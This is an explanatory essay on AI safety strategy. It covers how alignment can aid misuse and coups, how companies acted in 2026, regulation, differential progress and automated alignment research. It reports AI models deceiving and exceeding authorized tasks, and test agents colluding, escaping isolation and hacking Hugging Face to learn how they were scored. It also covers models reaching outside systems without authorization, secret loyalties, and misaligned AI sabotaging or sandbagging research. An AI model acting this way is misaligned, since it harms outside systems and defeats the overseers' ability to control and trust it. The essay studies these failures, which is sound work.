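Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues that whether any technical advance is safe depends on the society that receives it. An obedient AI can help its user build a dangerous one, and a truthful AI can answer questions from someone trying to build one. Tools for understanding models can speed up their development. He also thinks safety advances almost always bring powerful AI closer, because companies quickly use them to improve their products and internal software.

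Critch's claim that people can misuse every advance is hard to dispute, but it applies to nearly any useful technology and doesn't show that the harm outweighs the benefit. He wants alignment researchers to continue their work but think through who will use their ideas, and he accepts that faster progress can sometimes make the world safer. For example, if AI arrives later, it may suddenly have far more computing power to exploit.

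Guest and colleagues call the most direct form of misuse the *bad principal problem*, where the principal is the person or organization whose wishes the AI follows. If a totalitarian government is the principal, better alignment makes its surveillance more effective. It also makes powerful AI safer for the government to use, since an unreliable system might cause a disaster that hurts the rulers too.

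Whether alignment helps or prevents misuse therefore depends on whose wishes the model is trained to follow. OpenAI first used RLHF to make an early version of GPT-4 as helpful as possible to whoever was using it. When a tester pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI then used further RLHF to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. This enforced the developer's wishes against harmful users, but neither round of training would stop a developer that wanted to do harm itself.

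Someone who steals or downloads a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can become the person whose instructions it follows. Guest and colleagues cite research in which people removed most of a model's safety training for a few hundred dollars on ordinary computers. Aligning AI with good values instead of with its owner would probably not remove this danger, because a technique that can instil good values can often instil other values. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) finds that some current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and that defining alignment differently is unlikely to prevent this in practice.

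### Why success at alignment can increase this risk

Let a be the chance that a powerful system obeys whoever controls it. If it doesn't obey, it causes a catastrophe with probability L. If it does, there is a chance m that the person in control wants to cause a catastrophe, and a chance H that such a person succeeds. The total risk is

Risk = (1 − a) × L + a × m × H

Suppose L is 0.5, H is 0.8 and m is 0.1. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the risk from disobedient AI from 25% to 5%, while the risk from misuse rises from 4% to 7.2%. Total risk falls from 29% to about 12%, so alignment is still very valuable in this example despite the added risk from misuse.

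Alignment raises total risk only if m × H is greater than L. With these numbers, the person in control would have to be more than 62.5% likely to want a catastrophe for that to happen. This is the best reply to people who consider alignment harmful because bad actors could use it. Aligning a superintelligence makes it dangerous only in some people's hands instead of everyone's.

The reply is weaker if people would hesitate to deploy a system they could not control. If they refused to use it 60% of the time, L would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, and alignment would increase total risk once m passed 25%. This is the dangerous valley again, except that the harm comes from what the system's owner wants. The formula also weights all catastrophes equally, so anyone who thinks a dictatorship is less bad than extinction should accept more misuse in exchange for control.

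The number of people with access matters even more. If 100 people each control a system and each has a 1% chance of wanting a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If one such person is enough to cause one, misuse is about as dangerous as a system that nobody controls.

Michael Nielsen's 2025 case against making alignment the main goal relies on this kind of wide access. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. A well-aligned commercial system would refuse, but armies, open-source developers and people who object to censorship may build systems that would comply. He calls a cheap technology that could end humanity a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows whether one exists, but a superintelligence might find it much sooner than people would. He thinks alignment research hastens such a discovery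 by making superintelligence easier to sell. This gives companies a strong reason to fund alignment, while almost nobody funds work to stop dangerous technologies from spreading.

One objection is that an aligned superintelligence could refuse to develop technologies that society cannot handle, or help defend against them. But its owners would have to want such a system and stop others from building a different kind. Nielsen also plays down the danger that AI systems running much of the world's infrastructure could turn against people, which could happen without any recipe for ruin. His argument shows that alignment is not enough if dangerous capabilities spread, and that alignment research does harm only if it speeds up their spread by enough to outweigh the protection from rogue AI.

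### Seizing power with loyal AI

Giving only a few people access to superintelligence would reduce the chance that a cult gets hold of it, but those few could use it to take over a country. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of advanced AI projects. Even dictators now need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. AI systems that replaced them and obeyed one person would remove this protection. AI systems might also have secret loyalties, or only a few officials might have access to superhuman skills in planning, persuasion and hacking.

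*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines AI that companies use internally before releasing it, and warns that a small group could use such AI to stage a coup without recruiting the many conspirators that a traditional coup requires. Good alignment makes this plan attractive, because giving weapons to an AI that might not obey would be a huge risk for the plotters.

Attempts to misuse AI can also increase the risk of losing control of it, because a plotter could overestimate how loyal the AI is. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with a great deal and could not easily have other people supervise it. A misaligned system would then have an excellent opportunity to take power for itself.

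*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and the outcome depends on accountability and institutions that can limit whoever has power. Davidson and colleagues suggest a middle course in which several parties share access to the most advanced systems, AI projects enforce rules against misuse, and governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Guest and colleagues recommend keeping a model's weights secret and offering it to ordinary users through a website, so that the developer can still block dangerous requests.

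Technical work is still needed alongside these measures. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to check AI systems for secret loyalties, which is similar to checking whether the systems have hidden aims of their own. Canale tried and failed to remove a planted backdoor without knowing its trigger, which suggests how hard this could be. Better ways to find hidden behaviour would reduce the danger of both rogue AI and a coup.

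*Position* (2026) warns that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censorship, but it opposes halting their work. It cites suicides linked to poorly aligned chatbots and the help criminals could get from systems without safeguards, and it expects misalignment to become more dangerous as AI acts more independently. *Misalignment or misuse?* takes the same view and looks for alignment methods that give harmful users less help.

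### How to recognize methods with small spillovers

One test of a safety measure is how it behaves when only capability changes. Ren and colleagues give an example from calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure, combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. Across language models, it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone. A researcher could therefore improve the Brier score by building a more knowledgeable model, but would have to improve calibration itself to do better on the other measure. Ren and colleagues want every new safety benchmark to come with its correlation with capability.

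Customers' willingness to pay is another clue. Guest and colleagues recommend judging alignment work by how much it reduces large-scale risks relative to how much it increases usefulness. By that standard, they favour detecting unusual behaviour, making AI averse to seeking power, and deliberately building small misaligned models to study. Companies have less reason to fund such work themselves, so it is less likely to duplicate what they would have done anyway. Some reviewers of the paper disagreed with these examples, so even experts find the ratio hard to judge.

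To find out whether a method would serve harmful users, researchers can ask what someone with full control of the model could do with it. *Misalignment or misuse?* proposes looking for methods that prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over the system's behaviour. It also wants every technical alignment paper to include a short assessment of possible misuse. Applied to the methods discussed so far, these two questions give roughly the following answers:

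| Method | Does it make AI easier to sell? | Does it help an owner with harmful aims? |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF for following instructions | Yes, a great deal | Yes |
| RLHF for refusing harmful requests | Somewhat, by preventing scandals | Little |
| AI-assisted oversight used in training | Yes, by improving the model's work | Yes |
| AI-assisted oversight used only as an alarm | A little | Yes, if the alarm detects disobedience to the owner |
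| Finding hidden aims or loyalties | A little | Yes if only the owner can use it, no if outsiders can |
| Removing dangerous skills | Little | No, unless the owner can restore them |

Whether the alarm and the search for hidden loyalties serve harmful users depends on who runs the check. A company can use a loyalty test to make sure that its models obey its chief executive, while an independent auditor can use the same test to make sure that they don't obey only the chief executive.

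Researchers could also control who learns about a method. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some dual-use findings only with people building safeguards. They acknowledge that secrecy would make the findings harder for others to check or build on, so it will often be the wrong choice. Sharing findings this way would also have done little to contain RLHF, since the companies best placed to use it for safety were the ones selling chatbots.

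## What AI companies have done when safety and speed conflicted

The race models show how rivals can discourage restraint, but not how much time or money a real company will give up for safety. Companies' own decisions are better evidence, although outsiders see a biased sample of them. Companies announce the delays they are proud of. Failures usually become public when a victim notices, an employee talks or a law requires disclosure, and a skipped test that led to no accident may never become public. Companies also choose how to explain their decisions, and a delay presented as a safety measure may have a commercial cause, so what a company gave up is better evidence than its stated reason.

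### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required stronger safeguards for more capable models. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company would need stronger protections against misuse and theft. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if those protections weren't ready in time. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

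The policy had worked while safeguards were affordable. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had introduced its third level of protections alone, in May 2025, at reasonable cost. The next levels looked much harder to implement. RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic's position resembles that of the developer in the adoption model that accepts every safeguard until the tax exceeds its limit.

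Anthropic also had trouble telling when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

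Technical ability was therefore part of the problem. But a company can pause without perfect security or a conclusive test, and Anthropic was no longer willing to promise to pause alone. One executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if it fell behind, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

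The old commitment was weaker than it sounded. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Anthropic also argued that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

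Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards that it could relax if rivals didn't match them. Its new policy promises weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The policy also turned protection against theft by governments into a recommendation for the whole industry. Existing safeguards stayed in place, and Anthropic promised a public risk report every three to six months, though it still mostly assesses itself. A voluntary rule can also change quickly, and Anthropic revised this one three more times by the end of May.

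Williams and Freund eventually preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not keep. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Eleven companies had adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, so they might also follow it in weakening them. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its word.

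Anthropic faced criticism over the change on 18 November, the day before its shares began trading. Signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused it of racing to build self-improving AI that it considers dangerous, and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, MIRI's president Nate Soares and Stephen Casper. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organizers also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills and of presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage.

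The statement is poor evidence that Anthropic is less careful than its rivals. It singled the company out for presenting itself as a safety company, and one signatory founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. It also said Anthropic had "quietly" weakened its pledges, although the company had explained the change in a long public post. Its point about investors is stronger, because people who buy shares hoping for rapid AI self-improvement have a reason to oppose a slowdown. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the company still wanted to show that careful development could succeed commercially.

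### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026), cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorized tasks.

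OpenAI's first constraint was technical ability, because it had failed to train a model that met its own standard. It was then willing to withhold the model, even though no rule required its rivals to do the same. This is an exception to the pattern in which companies restrain themselves in response to findings only when their competitors face the same restriction.

OpenAI gave up little by waiting, though. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the model roughly tied with Anthropic's best on Epoch AI's capability score, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI may have lost some weeks of sales, but it stayed competitive. It also had commercial reasons to wait, since few businesses want an assistant that deceives them or exceeds its instructions.

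The decision shows that OpenAI will accept a short delay when its tests reveal a fault that customers might notice. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept a year's delay to look for hidden aims. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the tests its predecessor failed would be more informative, because a company can meet a standard either by improving the model or by relaxing the standard.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

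OpenAI had particular reason to be careful in autumn 2026. That July, while it was testing its agents' hacking abilities, many of them attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

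The agents' behaviour was an alignment failure, and no company yet knows how to rule out such behaviour. But OpenAI also failed to contain the agents, and containment requires less new science. A developer can cut a test off from the internet, supervise the agents more closely and stop the test when they do something unexpected. These precautions take staff time and can make a test less realistic, but they don't make the finished product worse.

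Other companies had similar problems. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from tests and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta had also disclosed an incident. In October, after finding further unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. So at least one leading company was able to take that precaution, but it did so only after several incidents.

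Judging OpenAI's willingness to act requires knowing what it knew beforehand. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a New York Times report that executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If those warnings described this kind of failure, OpenAI could have done more with methods it already had. California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The allegation does not establish that the attack was foreseeable, and warnings that turned out to be right are easier to recognize afterwards.

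### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

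The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The two accounts may both be partly true, because a company can have a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets and also want to control what an evaluator hears. To choose between them, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared and how OpenAI treats similar breaches unrelated to safety. OpenAI was not forced to act as it did by the lack of a technical method. Whatever its motive, evaluators will learn less if employees become afraid to talk to them, and this would weaken several proposals for slowing AI that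 depend on evaluators inside companies.

### Calls to slow down

In the first of its calls, published on 4 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that alignment research and institutions could keep up. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes the proposal as short on specifics. Anthropic suggested arms control agreements as a loose model and wanted the leading companies to take part and prove that they had slowed down.

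Some people were suspicious of the timing because Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares only days earlier. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa didn't consider it "a genuine call to slow down" and thought a slowdown had no chance of happening. He also saw little cause for concern about self-improving AI, which he considered much less dangerous than Anthropic did.

OpenAI took a more limited position that week. According to Invezz's *Recursive self-improvement* (2026), it asked Congress for a federal framework under which a government body would evaluate the most capable models, and it supported monitoring progress towards self-improvement. Monitoring could help verify a slowdown, but a company can comply with it without slowing down.

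Staff at frontier companies also petitioned for pacing. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that he had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now thought that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He cited the speed of recent progress and the attack on Hugging Face, and warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

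His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which can help make a slowdown verifiable but doesn't slow anyone down by itself.

Rivals' responses were mixed. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would postpone its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that the company was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion privately at the time, so it was not giving up the money it needed to race. By December, OpenAI also said it wanted to pace the frontier (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

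The releases of that autumn show no slowdown. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on Epoch AI's capability index. The previous record was 169, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equaled about four months of progress at the usual rate. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it about a week later. Amodei had not promised to stop releasing models, and developers had probably done much of the work on these models before his September essay, so a slowdown would show up first in later generations.

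### How far Anthropic slowed down alone

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, is the best evidence of what Anthropic will give up for safety. The company had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January and would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. It had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused some releases. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

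Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the loss from delay. In a race between three companies, a month's delay lowers a company's expected payoff by about 2.75%, so six weeks would lower it by about 4%. That is a real sacrifice, but a small one for a company that thinks its technology might escape human control. Investors did not obviously object either. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, although many other things can affect a share price.

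Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay, and that the delay had allowed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but it suggests that many had gone unfixed more from a lack of attention than from a lack of technical knowledge.

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei, its chief executive, wants a law that would at first set the period at 60 to 90 days for every company. Anthropic's own period is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long, and this gap is one of the most direct public measures of how much competition reduces a company's willingness to wait.

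In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers the offer hopelessly small. He supposes that six more generations of models would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, and the real delay could be shorter because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. On the same assumptions, Amodei's preferred law would add 12 to 18 months.

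Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Amodei answers that stopping would let authoritarian states build AI first and deprive people of its benefits. In Gan's model, a near-total halt by one of three companies lowers the risk somewhat but leaves that company with almost no chance of winning. That is a far greater sacrifice than Anthropic has shown itself willing to make.

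Amodei's case for staying in the race rests on what he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but suspects some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in. He also objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that its standards would be far too low even if everyone matched them.

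### Safety budgets and ratings

Companies' spending would be better evidence than their essays, but public figures are sparse. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying AI risks, addressing them and informing the public, but he doesn't give a number. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, which would let outsiders check whether safety work was keeping up with growth. The 5% share of computing power in Gan's model is an assumption, so it isn't evidence of what companies spend.

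OpenAI made the best-known promise of a specific share in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible had never received that much, and OpenAI had by then disbanded it. Even accurate figures could mislead, because a company could count RLHF for following instructions as safety work although it mainly improves the product, or leave out security engineers who protect a model from theft.

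Independent ratings are broader but depend on what companies disclose. In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, reviewers gave no company more than a C+ overall or more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute campaigns against superintelligence and may judge harshly, and the grades predate companies' 2026 decisions. Still, they suggest that companies did better on ordinary safeguards than on preventing an existential catastrophe. Nobody has a proven method for that, so a low grade can reflect a lack of ability as much as a lack of will.

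### The White House accord

The American government responded to the year's incidents mainly by asking companies to police themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Nvidia designs the chips on which most of the others depend. Mascellino describes four layers of controls and audits:

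1. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including the dangers of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons, and make sure that models don't access outside systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
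4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The accord creates no new legal requirements and sets no penalties, though it mentions that governments might eventually turn these measures into law. Trump called it morally binding. The accord also puts no limit on speed, which is why Gan expects the race to continue. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility.

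The external auditor is the most useful part for changing incentives, because an audit can reveal neglect that customers and rivals would otherwise miss. But a company that ignores its auditor's findings risks only embarrassment, and only if someone publishes them. The fourth layer, a board committee that can overrule managers, has a similar weakness because it serves a company whose shareholders lose money if a rival gets ahead.

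All the signatories are American, so the accord doesn't resolve the worry about China either. The White House had agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But days after the accord was signed, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down wider cooperation.

### European penalties

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers*, The Next Web, August 2026). These powers apply to every company that sells such models in Europe, so a company that adopts a required safeguard need not fall behind a rival that would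 otherwise skip it.

The size of the fine limits its effect. For any company with annual revenue above €500 million, the maximum is 3% of that revenue, or about 11 days' worth. That is enough to make a company run tests or hire auditors when it otherwise wouldn't. It may not be enough if the company believes that complying would make it lose the lead in a race for superintelligence. Exclusion from the European market is a stronger threat, since the losses continue until the company complies, but a developer close to a decisive advantage might accept even that.

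The Commission has not yet shown how it will use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the law would not cover some of the most dangerous activity, because a company can use a model to build its successor without selling that model in Europe.

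Amodei's proposed American law would cover that gap. It would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and it would restrict companies' internal use of their new models through the waiting period and broader limits on the pace of progress. He would also keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had followed every rule. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but can't ensure safety alone. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, as they could after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

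## Choosing which research to advance first

*Differential progress* means advancing protective knowledge ahead of the dangerous capability it protects against, because protection against human extinction has to arrive before the danger does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an early version in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought a ban on a technology with large commercial potential probably couldn't stop everyone from developing it, and that with some technologies a single violation could be fatal. But he thought people could influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps which comes first, for example by speeding up vaccines and disease sensors and delaying biological weapons.

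The order of discoveries can matter more than their number. Suppose researchers will eventually discover both a dangerous technology and a complete defence against it, and that without the defence the technology has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If the defence comes two years after the technology, the chance of catastrophe is 19%. If the defence comes first, the chance is zero, even though people end up with the same knowledge. Research that brought both discoveries forward by a year would leave the chance at 19%, while research that brought only the defence forward by a year would cut it to 10%. Anders Sandberg argues in *Differential Technology Development* that there is no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long ocean voyages, and that if they had come first, they could have prevented enormous epidemics in the Americas.

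*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into advice for funders and regulators. It suggests advancing safety technologies, defences and substitutes, as well as delaying dangerous technologies. Alignment is a safety technology because it changes the dangerous system itself, as carbon capture changes a coal power station. Better computer security is a defence against a rogue AI, and a narrow tool might be a substitute for a general-purpose agent.

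The strategy requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to be able to change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. Bostrom's essay illustrates how hard foresight can be. He wanted superintelligence early because it could help with other dangers, and humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. But if an early superintelligence leaves researchers less time to learn how to align it, the same principle is a reason to slow it down.

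### Safety range and capability frontier

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a simple model of how much protection is enough. A developer's *capability frontier* is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far. The edge of its *safety range* is the most powerful AI it could build and deploy safely, like the safety threshold in the pacing model. The developer avoids disaster as long as its frontier stays inside its range. Safety progress widens the range, and *capability restraint* keeps the frontier inside it through caution, agreements or law. Developers also need *risk evaluation* to tell where the frontier and the edge of the range are.

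Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of slime that release poison gas when touched. The explorers need a heat lamp to melt the slime, a torch to see it, and the ability to stand still until it melts.

Invented numbers can show how research and delay interact. Superintelligence is at 100 on a scale of capability. A developer's frontier is at 60 and rises by 20 points a year, so the developer will build superintelligence in two years. The developer's safety range now extends to 70. The table gives the upper end of that range when the developer reaches superintelligence. It must be at least 100 for the outcome to be safe. "Extra research" means that researchers work 50% faster and so do three years' work in two, while "delay" means that the developer takes a year longer.

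| Yearly growth of the safety range | No change | Extra research | One year's delay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 90 | 100 | 100 | 115 |
| 7 points | 84 | 91 | 91 | 101.5 |
| 3 points | 76 | 79 | 79 | 83.5 |
| 0 points | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

If the range grows by 10 points a year, either a year's worth of extra research or a year of delay is enough. At 7 points a year, the developer needs both. Together they add 17.5 points instead of 14, because research is also faster during the extra year. At 3 points a year, even both fall far short. The developer would have to wait eight years for research at its original speed, and no delay would be long enough if researchers were learning nothing useful.

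The delay also has to come at the right moment. At 7 points a year, the frontier leaves the safety range after about nine months if nothing changes. A developer that slowed down only on the verge of superintelligence would already have spent a year outside the range.

The sharp edge is unrealistic, since danger probably rises gradually and research that falls short of 100 could still reduce it. A commenter on one of Carlsmith's later essays also pointed out that a company doing everything right might be able to safely deploy far more powerful AI than it could safely handle in practice. Carlsmith had already listed this among his simplifications and preferred to keep the model simple. The difference matters here because a developer's willingness affects both sides of the model. A method does not widen a developer's range if the developer rejects its tax as too high, just as two of the three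 developers in the earlier example gained nothing from a method with a 30% tax.

### How much delay is worth having

Delay also does harm, because people die while they wait for whatever benefits a safe superintelligence would bring, and other catastrophes may strike. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), supposes that about 0.75% of people die each year and that the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI is 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, however high that risk starts. He thinks researchers could easily achieve this for a few years, though maybe not for decades.

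Long delays may also be impossible to enforce. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a group with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow this progress, since researchers need computing power for their experiments. Carlsmith expects that a large coalition of countries could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling chips, but doubts it could do so for decades.

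Sandberg's survey of past bans supports this. Bans tended to work when a technology needed large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people wanted it, or when one authority could decide on a ban and enforce it. They tended to fail when people could develop the technology cheaply in places that were hard to monitor. AI data centres are large and visible, but algorithms are not, and many people want better AI. An eight-year wait, as in the third row of the table, would therefore be very hard to arrange.

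### What racing does to safety research

If the developer in the table raced at 40 points a year, it would reach superintelligence in one year instead of two. Its safety range would extend to 80 instead of 90 in the first row and to 77 instead of 84 in the second. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same argument in *Against racing to AGI*. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers can use the systems at each level of capability for only half as long, so they will know less about safety at every later level.

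Racing also makes some existing research less useful. Tests for dangerous capabilities and audits for hidden aims lose much of their value if the developer will release a dangerous model anyway. *Control* methods, which try to prevent an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned, work only up to a certain level of capability, so they give little protection if the developer can't stop there.

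The usual reply is that safety researchers need frontier models, because results from weak systems may not apply to strong ones and strong systems can do some of the research themselves. *The Checklist*, a plan for Anthropic's safety work, warns that this work depends largely on access to frontier technology, and lists a shortage of computing power among the things that could cut off that access.

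This is a good reason not to use up a limited amount of delay on models too weak for researchers to learn much from, but it doesn't justify racing. If researchers can learn how to align a system at level 80 only by studying one, a faster developer gives them that system sooner. That developer also moves on to level 90 sooner, so researchers have no more time to learn from the first system before they face the second. Racing would have no downside only if researchers learned everything useful from a model almost as soon as they had it.

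In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith suggests using the available delay in a "sweet spot", where AI is capable enough to transform safety work but still unable to overpower humanity, given the precautions people take. He admits that it might not exist, or that developers might pass through it too quickly. Waiting for it also has a drawback, because governments and companies could use an earlier slowdown to practise coordinating and set up inspections. Others would also have to place a lot of trust in a developer that races to the edge of the sweet spot and promises to slow down there.

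### Automated alignment research

Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. If AI takes over most capability research while people still do most of the safety research, frontier capabilities could exceed the safety range very quickly. In another essay from 2025, Carlsmith therefore proposes aiming first for AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence, since anyone who could align one could also build the weaker system. It may be much easier, and the weaker system could then help with the remaining alignment research.

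The first obstacle is judging whether the AI's research is good, which is harder than measuring gains in capability. Much alignment research resembles ordinary science, in which people can check experiments even without a single decisive metric. Other questions are closer to philosophy, such as whether an argument about a future system's behavior is sound, and people have a poor record of agreeing on those. Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first and use it to develop better ways of checking the rest.

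Another obstacle is that a misaligned AI might sabotage the research or do worse work than it could. In 2025, Anthropic gave this as a reason to study sabotage, when it thought it was plausibly within a couple of years of building models that could automate much of AI research. Experiments are again safer to delegate than philosophical arguments, because people are more likely to catch deliberate errors in experiments.

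Even if the technical obstacles disappear, developers still have to supply the computing power for safety research. Suppose a company can run 100,000 AI researchers and assigns 5% of them to safety. Raising that share to 25% would increase the number working on safety from 5,000 to 25,000 and reduce the number working on capability by about a fifth, from 95,000 to 75,000. This is a good trade for a company with a comfortable lead, but a company a few weeks ahead of its rivals might refuse it. The OpenAI team that was supposed to build an automated alignment researcher never received the 20% of computing power it was promised.

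Automation therefore makes technical progress depend more on developers' willingness to support it. A charity can pay human researchers without the companies' agreement, but it cannot give them thousands of copies of an unreleased model. But automation also lets a less willing developer achieve more. If AI researchers do ten years of alignment work in one, a developer that will wait only a year can still give them time to solve a fairly hard problem. Carlsmith offers no special remedy for companies that refuse. He writes that they simply have to invest the computing power, staff and time, and that extra time would remain extremely valuable even with automated research.

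### One more unit of effort

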